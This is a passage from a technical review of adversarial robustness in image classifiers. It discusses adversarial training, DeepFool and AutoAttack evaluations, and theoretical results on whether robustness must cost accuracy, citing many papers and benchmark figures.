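Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the one-step changes were too large. To test this, they fine-tuned a network on DeepFool examples whose changes they had multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. Magnifying the changes made the network less robust, because a large enough change can make the training label wrong. In one of their images, a handwritten "1" comes to look like a "7" as the change grows, but it keeps the label "1" in training. Learning wrong labels can harm both accuracy and distance.

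Other researchers have had mixed results with DeepFool examples. Yan and colleagues repeated the method on four networks and found distances 18% to 46% larger, with slightly higher accuracy each time. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed DeepFool examples with ordinary MNIST images. Altering 10% of each batch raised the distance by 15%, but altering half lowered it by 9% and reduced accuracy from 99.08% to 98.72%. It is unclear why altering half the images made the results worse when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues succeeded with altered images alone.

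### Why might a larger distance improve accuracy?

Yan and colleagues consider the accuracy gains unsurprising. The distance from a training image to the boundary is its margin, and a boundary that passes very close to training images may put similar new images on the wrong side. Increasing the margins should therefore reduce overfitting.

Cisse and colleagues formalize this by dividing the space of possible images into small cells of width γ. Within one cell, the loss can vary by at most γ times the combined Lipschitz constant of the network and loss. If the training images are spread among the cells much as new images are, the loss on new images must be close to the training loss. A smaller Lipschitz constant makes this guarantee tighter.

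The guarantee is almost uninformative about real accuracies, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If γ is half the range of a pixel value, an MNIST image with 784 pixels can fall into any of 2^784 (about 10^236) cells, and there are only 60,000 training images. Real digits occupy a tiny part of that space, which must help, but the bound does not measure how much.

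The argument also assumes that the training loss stays low. A strong penalty raises it, which can hurt accuracy more than the reduced overfitting helps. For example, in the second phase, accuracy was lower for the gradient penalties on MNIST that gave larger distances, across all three penalties.

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, report another case in which the most accurate network was not the most robust. Their method adds adversarial changes to the outputs of a network's hidden layers during training, reusing gradients from the previous batch to save time. For a small network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while training on one-step adversarial examples raised it to 40.5%. But the network trained on one-step examples was slightly more robust.

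To find out why, they measured how strongly each network responded to changes in different directions. One-step training weakened the response in every direction, including those that help tell the classes apart. Their own method mainly weakened the directions to which the network already responded least. This is a plausible reason why distance and accuracy do not always improve together. Reducing sensitivity in any direction that leads to an error can increase the distance, but accuracy improves only if the network does not need that direction to recognise the classes.

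### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Training a network to increase DeepFool's estimates can move the network's boundary away from the images, or it can shape the network's scores so that DeepFool takes a longer route to an error. Only the first increases the true distance. Yan and colleagues partly check for this by also measuring their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with other attacks. The distances in this table are ordinary L2 distances, and the last column gives robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, with L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

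| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.81 → 1.64 (+102%) | 0.84 → 1.58 (+88%) | 1.2% → 33.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.48 → 2.05 (+39%) | 1.40 → 1.84 (+31%) | 26.2% → 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.18 → 0.36 (+100%) | 0.29 → 0.47 (+62%) | 21.3% → 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.30 → 0.40 (+33%) | 0.41 → 0.50 (+22%) | 34.4% → 51.1% |

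The gain is smaller under the Carlini-Wagner attack on all four networks, as one would expect if part of it were specific to DeepFool. But most of the gain remains, and robust accuracy also improved considerably in a norm the penalty did not target.

The Carlini-Wagner results on CIFAR-10 are odd because the attack found larger changes than DeepFool, when it normally finds smaller ones. Yan and colleagues may have run it with too little computation, or the two averages may cover different images. Either way, these results can't be used to measure how much DeepFool overstates the distances on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results are a more useful check.

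For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues report results only for DeepFool and the one-step attack. The roughly 50% gains on AlexNet and ResNet-18 were therefore measured with DeepFool, the same attack that the training used.

All the average distances for Jacobian regularisation also come from DeepFool, which may overstate the distance more for the penalised network than for the undefended one. If the scores become steeper on the way to the boundary, DeepFool's linear step goes too far past it, and the search ends there. In the undefended MNIST network, the average norm of the Jacobian was 34% higher at DeepFool's adversarial examples than at the original images. In the penalised network it was 75% higher, probably because the penalty flattens the scores only at the training images.

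Later research supports using stronger tests. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and applied it to 49 models from papers on defences, 43 trained for L-infinity robustness and 6 for L2. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes many inflated early results to gradient masking.

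Weaker attacks can also suggest gains that AutoAttack does not find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AutoAttack with a combination of the one-step attack and projected gradient descent. In two of the training set-ups, robustness improved under the weaker combination but did not change under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training to less than 10%. When a fixed perturbation size defeats almost every model, accuracy at that size can fail to show a real but modest gain in distance. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) argues for stronger minimum-norm attacks partly for this reason, since they give the whole distribution of distances instead of one accuracy figure.

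The input-gradient penalty has since had a more demanding test. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) evaluated a network trained with a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient against AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Adding further attacks with different losses raised the success rate by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation. The network's accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change grew. When gradients are masked, accuracy can level off above zero because the attack keeps missing errors, however large a change it may make. So a penalty of this kind can produce robustness that is not just an effect of a weak attack, but the test does not show how much the average distance rose in the original 2017 networks.

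Yan and colleagues published their code for Deep Defense, and Jakubovitz and Giryes published theirs for Jacobian regularisation, so researchers could run the same check on both methods. They would train each network with and without the penalty and attack both versions with several of the best minimum-norm attacks. They could also use the image-by-image results from these runs to compare the two versions' accuracy with a paired test.

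## Must accuracy fall once the distance is large enough?

Accuracy must fall once the average adversarial distance passes a limit that depends on how far apart the classes are. On standard image datasets, ordinarily trained networks are far below that limit. Below it, theorems reach different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about the data. In some problems the most accurate classifier relies on features that are easy to alter, and in others a model can increase its average distance only by making fewer errors.

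If a classifier correctly labels two inputs of different classes, a distance D apart, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. If it first changes at a distance t from the first input, that input's adversarial distance is at most t and the second input's is at most D − t, so their average is at most D/2. The closest MNIST digits of different classes that Risse and colleagues found were 3.03 apart in L2, so the average adversarial distance for that pair cannot exceed about 1.5 while the classifier labels both correctly.

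The limit no longer holds if the classifier gets one of the two inputs wrong. If it assigns both to the second input's class, the first input's distance drops to zero, but the second's can be larger than D. The extreme case is a constant classifier, whose prediction no perturbation can change.

### Separated classes

A classifier can label every input correctly and still have an adversarial distance of at least half the smallest gap between classes on each one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* for datasets they call r-separated, in which any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class.

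Suppose an attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is still less than r from its own class, and more than r from every other class, because the original image was at least 2r from those. The label therefore stays correct, so the classifier has perfect accuracy and an adversarial distance of at least r on every input.

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four training sets in L-infinity. (Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.)

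| Dataset | Usual attack size | Shortest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| Street-view house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, half the distance between classes is larger than the usual attack size. For CIFAR-10, this half-distance is about 20 times the average adversarial distance of an ordinarily trained network.

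These measurements come from finite datasets, though, and the shortest distance can only shrink as a dataset grows. With 10,000 images from each dataset, Risse and colleagues found larger distances, such as 0.27 instead of 0.212 for CIFAR-10. With unlimited data, some images of different classes might be very close together. Yang and colleagues reply that such images must be rare, since they hardly ever appear in the test sets either, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

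### Reliable and fragile features

The best-known argument for an unavoidable conflict assumes classes that overlap. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability, and it has two kinds of features:

- One reliable feature equals the class (+1 or −1) with probability p, such as 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
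- Many weak features follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. Their mean is η in class +1 and −η in class −1, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore gives the correct class 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

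Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03, so the classifier that uses the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The attack can't reverse the sign of the reliable feature, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

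No classifier can combine the two advantages. After the attack, an input of class +1 whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. Any classifier that answers "+1" to such inputs is right about the first kind and wrong about the second. The first kind is 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so each point of ordinary error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with an error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

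δ p/(1 − p)

against L-infinity changes of size 2η or more. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including neural networks of any size.

It limits robust accuracy at every perturbation size from 0.06 upwards, so it also limits the area under the robustness curve. The last column of the table below gives the resulting limit on the average L-infinity distance, counting misclassified inputs as zero and any distance above 1 as 1.

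| Test accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy at 0.06 | Highest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.08 |
| 99% | 19% | 0.24 |
| 96% | 76% | 0.77 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 |

The classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves exactly the values in the last row, so giving up 4.9 points of accuracy can multiply the average distance by about 12.

More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this point to a simplified version of the networks behind language models, which classifies a new input by reading labelled examples supplied with it. The paper proves that, for classes that follow normal distributions, adversarial training can lower such a model's ordinary accuracy even with unlimited training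 data. The weights that are best under attack point in a different direction from those that are best without an attack.

Yang and colleagues object that real images do not resemble the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. The classes in that construction overlap, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features, being normally distributed, can take any value. The attack is also large compared with the gap between the classes. Its size, 2η, equals the full L-infinity distance between the two class means of the weak features. The usual attacks on images are at most about a third of the shortest distance between classes.

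Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some dataset, the best current models may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training removes. They give some evidence from linear classifiers on MNIST, where training on more of the weakly predictive pixels raised accuracy and reduced robustness.

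Both points can be true. In practice, the loss of accuracy depends on how often a classifier would be right using only features that stay reliable under attack. In the construction that share is p, so full robustness lowers accuracy by 5 points when p is 95% and by only a tenth of a point when p is 99.9%. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for photographs. It also depends on the size of the attack, because a larger one makes more features unreliable.

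### Errors and near-errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split robust error into two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error at size ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. If a model has 5% ordinary error and 45% boundary error, its robust error is the sum of the two, 50%. A second model with 15% ordinary error and 30% boundary error has a robust error of 45%, so it is more robust but less accurate than the first.

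This equation holds for any classifier and any data. A model may reduce one part without increasing the other, so the equation does not imply a conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived a training method from it called TRADES, which adds a penalty for answers that change near the training images. The penalty's weight sets the balance between the two parts.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" shows that a conflict is possible, using inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but every input is within 0.1 of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. The average distance differs even more. It is 0.03 for the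 first classifier and infinite for the second, because no change to the half of the inputs that the second gets right can make it answer wrongly.

Real classes are unlikely to alternate like this everywhere, but they may do so in places. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study the general case in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. A small region where one class is slightly more likely may be surrounded by a region where the other class is. A classifier can predict the surrounding class in both regions, which lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, or predict the more likely class in each, which leaves every input near the boundary between them open to attack.

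The theorem compares the two losses along a single feature. If the class probabilities change at a steady rate, erasing an island of width h lowers accuracy by an amount proportional to h², because a narrow island is small and only weakly predictive. Keeping it exposes a share of inputs proportional to the attack size r. The most robust classifier therefore erases islands narrower than about √r, ignoring constant factors. For r = 0.01, that width is 0.1, ten times the attack size.

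From this they derive a trade-off for classifiers learned from data. For a range of attack sizes, if a learning method's worst-case ordinary error falls as fast as possible as the training set grows, its robust error cannot also fall as fast as possible. They measure robust error at one attack size at a time and do not study the average distance.

The loss of accuracy can be small when the most accurate boundary is smooth. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the boundary with the lowest robust error at perturbation size ε then stays within a constant times ε of the most accurate one. If the most accurate boundary has corners, the limit is a constant times √ε. The theorem allows classifiers of any shape and assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the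 boundary.

That assumption also implies that a small shift reduces accuracy very little. At the most accurate boundary, both classes are equally likely, so the shift is as likely to correct the classification of an input there as to make it wrong. The loss grows with the square of the shift, so for a smooth boundary, halving ε cuts the largest possible loss to about a quarter. Accuracy also hardly changed near its peak in the two-feature example of weight decay.

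These results show what is possible with full knowledge of the data. Morris and colleagues also have a version for finite training sets, but it needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of input values. For MNIST images and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10^1,000 examples.

### When more distance requires fewer errors

In some problems, an accurate classifier can be fooled only because it still makes a few errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give an example in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The task is to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, usually in 500 dimensions.

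"Adversarial Spheres" reports a network that made no errors on 20 million random points from two concentric spheres, each a separate class. The search for nearby errors stayed on the starting point's sphere, so the true class could not change. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

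Their theorem explains how both can be true. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. An error region that covers 1% of the surface must reach almost to an equator, and so it comes close to most points. If a model misclassifies a share m of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(m)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. For n = 500, this is 0.10 at 1% error and 0.14 at 0.1% error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set, and found all of them close to this limit. On this task, a model can therefore become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors.

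A similar limit holds for normally distributed inputs. Suppose each input value has standard deviation σ and a classifier is wrong on a region with probability m, where m is below one half. The median L2 distance from a random input to that region is at most

−σ Φ⁻¹(m).

This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states that, for σ = 1, if a region has probability Φ(a), then the points within η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η). If the region is the set of errors, setting η = −a makes this bound Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all inputs lie within −a of an error. The bound is exact when the errors are all the points on one side of a flat boundary.

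| Error rate | Largest possible median distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in 600,000 | 4.65σ |

A model at the limit can increase its distance only by making fewer errors. At an error rate of one in 100, the distance is 2.33σ. Cutting that error rate by a factor of ten increases the distance by a third, and doubling the distance requires an error rate of one in 600,000.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied this limit to real image networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Copies of one photograph with Gaussian noise added follow a normal distribution, even though photographs themselves do not. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original. If the network gets 1% of such copies wrong, the median copy is at most 0.23 from an image it gets wrong. The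 five networks they tested were close to this limit. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

The result therefore links distance to accuracy on *noisy* images. Ford and colleagues say it does not contradict reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. A network could improve on noisy images while getting worse on clean ones.

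For clean images, the error rate alone sets a much looser limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region containing 1% of MNIST digits by drawing a flat boundary across the direction in which digits vary most. The average L2 distance to this region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error. No theorem based only on the error rate could therefore rule out a much larger distance for that network, though 6.59 may not be achievable, since no trained model has an error region like the one they drew.

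Unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions, digits vary far more in some directions than in others. In the two-feature weight decay example, a classifier could also increase its average adversarial distance while losing accuracy, because it started well below the limit.

These arguments also apply only to classifiers that make some errors, as *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out. If a classifier makes no errors on the spheres, the theorem sets no limit on adversarial distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network of a suitable design on unlimited data, and it had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on one million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples.

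In a more recent theorem of this type, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained, so the result cannot show what happens to accuracy as distance grows.

### Limits for simple classifiers

Some of the earliest theorems bound the average distance directly, but only for certain types of classifier. Fawzi and colleagues proved one theorem for linear classifiers and another for quadratic classifiers, which multiply pairs of pixels. Both theorems bound the average distance to any change in the classifier's answer.

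The linear limit is easy to derive from the tilting angle in the weight decay section. With two equally large classes, the average signed distance is at most half the distance between the class means. A misclassified input at a distance s from the boundary counts as −s in that average and as +s in the any-change average, a difference of 2s. If the boundary passes through the origin, s cannot exceed M, the largest norm of any input. With an error rate of R, the average distance is therefore at most

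½ × (distance between the class means) + 2MR.

If errors count as zero, the last term is MR instead. Either way, a linear classifier with few errors cannot be robust when the class means are close together. Fawzi and colleagues expect this to be common with images, because objects in one class appear in many positions and shapes, which blurs the class means.

For the four-pixel images of bright lines described in the first section, half the distance between the class means is 0.1. The classifier based on total brightness has an average adversarial distance of 0.1, so no linear classifier without errors can have a larger one.

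For a quadratic classifier that makes no errors, the average adversarial distance is at most 2√(KS). S measures how much the two classes differ in the average products of their pixel values, and K limits how far the classifier may favour one class. For the line images, S is 1.2, and K is 1 for the classifier that detects the line's direction, so the limit is 2.19. That classifier's actual average distance is 0.71. The quadratic theorem is much looser than the linear one, and it allows for a robust classifier but does not prove that one exists.

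Fawzi and colleagues then scaled images of handwritten fours and fives to a norm of 1 and trained SVMs to tell them apart. The more flexible SVMs use polynomials or a radial kernel, which compares an image with individual training images. A narrower radial kernel can fit finer detail.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
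| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Radial kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Radial kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 |

Among these SVMs, average adversarial distance and accuracy rose together, and the classifier with the fewest errors had four times the distance of the linear one. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. A classifier that gets every training image right cannot have an average adversarial distance above 0.72 on those images, and the best of these SVMs reached nearly half that limit.

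This supports the view of Fawzi and colleagues that accuracy and adversarial distance can conflict because the model is too simple. But the two can also conflict in flexible models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks, all far more flexible than an SVM, and found smaller adversarial distances in the more accurate ones.

### Why a robust classifier may be hard to learn

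The classifier in Yang's proof depends on every image that each class could contain, but a real learner has only a training set. The measured separation shows how close other classes come to an image, but not how close other images of its own class come. If a new image is 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.30 from the nearest of its own, the nearest-image rule misclassifies it, however well separated the classes are.

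Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. They point to the gap between training and test results. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, had 99.8% accuracy on unaltered training images but 83.5% on unaltered test images. If they are right, better training should narrow the difference in accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Bunzel finds that this difference has narrowed over the years but is still substantial. That is consistent with their view, but also with the possibility that a smaller loss is unavoidable.

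The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the problem. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a case where learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. The results are compatible because a distribution can be easy for ordinary learning and hard for robust learning without being the hardest case for either.

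Their method trains many robust models, each on a random half of the examples, and combines their answers. Combining them matters because, for some families of classifiers, a single member chosen using the data can't be relied on to be robust. The exact method trains a model on every possible subset of the data, which is feasible only for tiny datasets. The theorem also compares the learner with the most *robust* classifier in a given family. If that classifier is inaccurate on unaltered inputs, the learner may be too.

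Computation can also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one. The concentric spheres are a milder example. A robust classifier for them only has to measure a point's distance from the centre, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a general method that finds a nearly perfect one. According to the same paper, standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on this task in high dimensions.

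Hard training examples may add to the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which some examples are harder to classify than others. In this model, including more hard examples in adversarial training raises accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

### When a change alters the true class

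All the theorems that prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness use a definition under which an answer on a changed image is wrong if it differs from the *original* label. This is reasonable for changes too small to alter what the image shows. For larger changes the original label may no longer be right, and then the definition rewards a classifier for ignoring a real difference.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) proposes a stricter definition, in which an altered input counts as adversarial only if its original class is still the most probable one. In the striped example, a change that crosses into the next stripe changes the true class, so the classifier that follows the stripes correctly changes its prediction. It therefore has no adversarial examples by this definition, and the conflict disappears.

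The conflict in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues also disappears. In the numerical example, when the attack alters an input of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct, it moves the average of the weak features to about −0.03. The reliable feature still favours class +1 by 19 to 1, but the 10,000 weak features together favour class −1 by about 66 million to 1. An unaltered input with these values would almost certainly belong to class −1, which is why the most accurate classifier changes its answer.

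Defenders of the original definition can reply that the right standard is what people see, not the probabilities in a dataset. If an attacker slightly alters thousands of pixels in a photograph of a dog, people still see a dog, even if no unaltered dog photograph has that pattern of pixels. By this standard, the reliable feature represents what people see, and a classifier that follows the weak features is wrong. But if people also supply the labels, the feature they rely on should almost always agree with the label, so p should be close to 1. The theorem allows high accuracy and high robustness together when p is that high.

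The choice of definition matters most when the permitted change is large. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two ways to fool a classifier. A perturbation-based attack changes the classifier's output without changing the true class. An invariance-based attack changes the true class without changing the output. Average adversarial distance measures resistance only to the first kind, and making a classifier more vulnerable to the second can increase that distance.

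*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that accuracy falls when the norm does not match people's sense of which images are alike. Some changes of a given size turn one digit into another, while others of the same size leave it recognisable. A classifier whose answer stays the same under every change up to that size will misclassify the images that have become a different digit. The paper reports tests of robust MNIST models on digits altered so that people would read them differently. The models often gave the same answer as before the change, and the more robust a model was, the more often its answer differed from people's.

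## What happens in adversarially trained and larger networks?

Adversarial training can multiply the average adversarial distance of a CIFAR-10 network by about nine, much more than weight decay or training penalties do. It usually lowers test accuracy by several points, but larger networks and extra training images recover most of that loss. On MNIST, mild adversarial training increases the distance by more than a third with no detectable loss of accuracy.

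### Training at a fixed perturbation size

In its usual form, adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of

the largest loss(x + r, y) for any change r with ||r|| ≤ ε,

where ε is a size that the developers choose in advance. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change of that size or smaller, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. With ten attack steps per image, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ding and colleagues, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

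This procedure reduces the loss at the worst point within ε, which doesn't necessarily move the nearest error farther away. Suppose an image has one pixel, which an attacker can only increase, and ε is 1. The table shows two possible updates to the network. The wrong class's lead is its score minus the correct class's score, so the network's answer switches when the lead reaches zero.

| | Wrong class's lead after a change of r | Largest lead for r up to 1 | Adversarial distance |
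|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4r − 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Update A | 1.5r − 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Update B | 3r − 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Adversarial training at size 1 rates the two updates equally, although A brings the boundary closer and B pushes it away. Ding and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how ε compares with the image's current distance. If the two are equal, a successful update cannot reduce the distance. If ε is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the distance. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. (In the exact measurements on a small network described earlier, adversarial training reduced the distance in 7 of 35 cases.)

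The average adversarial distance of 500 CIFAR-10 training images rose while a network was adversarially trained at a fixed L2 perturbation size of 2.5. Some distances went well past 2.5, but at the end 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of an error. Training had mostly helped images that were already fairly robust.

If ε is too large, training can fail. With an L-infinity ε of 24/255, the network had 10.9% test accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead increased ε gradually from zero over 50 passes through the data, test accuracy reached 58.4%.

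### Choosing the size for each image

MMA training, short for max-margin adversarial training, sets the perturbation size for each image to that image's current adversarial distance. Its goal is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified images + β × (classification loss on misclassified images).

The constant β balances the two parts. Once an image's distance exceeds the limit d_max, increasing it further has no benefit, so very robust images cannot dominate the sum.

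The example above shows how training can increase d(x) without a formula for it. At the original boundary, r = 0.5, update A gives the wrong class a lead of 0.25, while update B puts it 0.5 behind. Reducing the wrong class's lead at the nearest error therefore favours update B, which increases the distance. MMA training does this by training on the nearest adversarial example it can find for each image. It runs projected gradient descent at the distance found in the previous pass, then searches back and forth along the resulting direction for the boundary. This search takes ten more runs of the network per image but no gradient calculations.

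Ding and colleagues compared MMA training with fixed-size training on the same network design. The table gives L2 distances on CIFAR-10, which they estimated by running the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 test images, counting misclassified images as having zero distance. Test accuracy is for the whole test set.

| Training | Test accuracy | Mean distance | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
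| Ordinary | 94.92% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fixed size 0.5 | 89.10% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Fixed size 1.0 | 83.25% | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Fixed size 1.5 | 75.80% | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Fixed size 2.5 | 65.17% | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| MMA, limit 1.0 | 88.02% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| MMA, limit 2.0 | 84.22% | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| MMA, limit 3.0 | 82.11% | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain in distance comes from the mildest training. Training at a fixed size of 0.5 multiplies the mean distance by nine but also more than doubles the number of errors. Going from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the mean by another 49% and lowers accuracy by another 24 points. Over the last part of that range, the median falls, but the mean keeps rising because the most robust images become even more robust.

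MMA training improves most on fixed-size training at the settings that produce the most robust networks. With a limit of 3.0, it gives nearly the same mean distance as fixed-size training at 1.5, with 6.3 points more accuracy. At milder settings the two methods are hard to tell apart, since two MMA runs with a limit of 1.0 differed by 0.9 points because of the random seed alone. All of these robust networks lose far more than half a point of accuracy.

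The L-infinity results are less reliable. At 8/255, Ding and colleagues measured 47.2% robust accuracy for an MMA network and 44.7% for an earlier network that Madry and colleagues trained with a fixed perturbation size. The order reverses on RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, with 41.4% for the MMA network and 44.0% for Madry's.

An early version of the method trained on correctly classified images only through their nearest adversarial examples. Attacks on the network's own gradients left its robust accuracy at 53.7%, but adding examples made for other networks reduced it to 46.3%. The loss had become so flat around the images that projected gradient descent missed errors. Ding and colleagues then gave ordinary images a third of the weight in the loss, which cut the gap between the two accuracies from 7.4 points to 3.0.

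The L2 distances in the table seem more reliable, because the MMA network with a limit of 1.0 had 66.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.5, almost the same as Ding's 66.2%.

### Extra data and larger networks

Recent robust networks are much more accurate than the early ones. These are CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. In the name WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

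| Network | Generated training images | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Madry's method | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

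The fairest comparison is between networks of the same design. The most accurate robust WideResNet-28-10 is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one, a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. It makes 21% more errors than the ordinary network, and the version with higher robust accuracy makes 45% more. These losses are much smaller than in the early networks, but they are still real, and the ordinary network was trained without the benefit of generated images.

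Extra data helps because adversarial training overfits badly. The network can learn to classify the whole neighbourhood of each training image correctly without becoming robust around new images. More images leave fewer gaps between these neighbourhoods. In the same 2020 study, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, additional images raised the test accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 network from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

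The computation required has grown quickly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 million generated images are 400 times the original set and 300 million are 6,000 times. This method requires training an image generator, using it to produce all those images, and then training the classifier on them with an attack at every step.

Four networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) help to isolate the effect of size, because they all used one million generated images:

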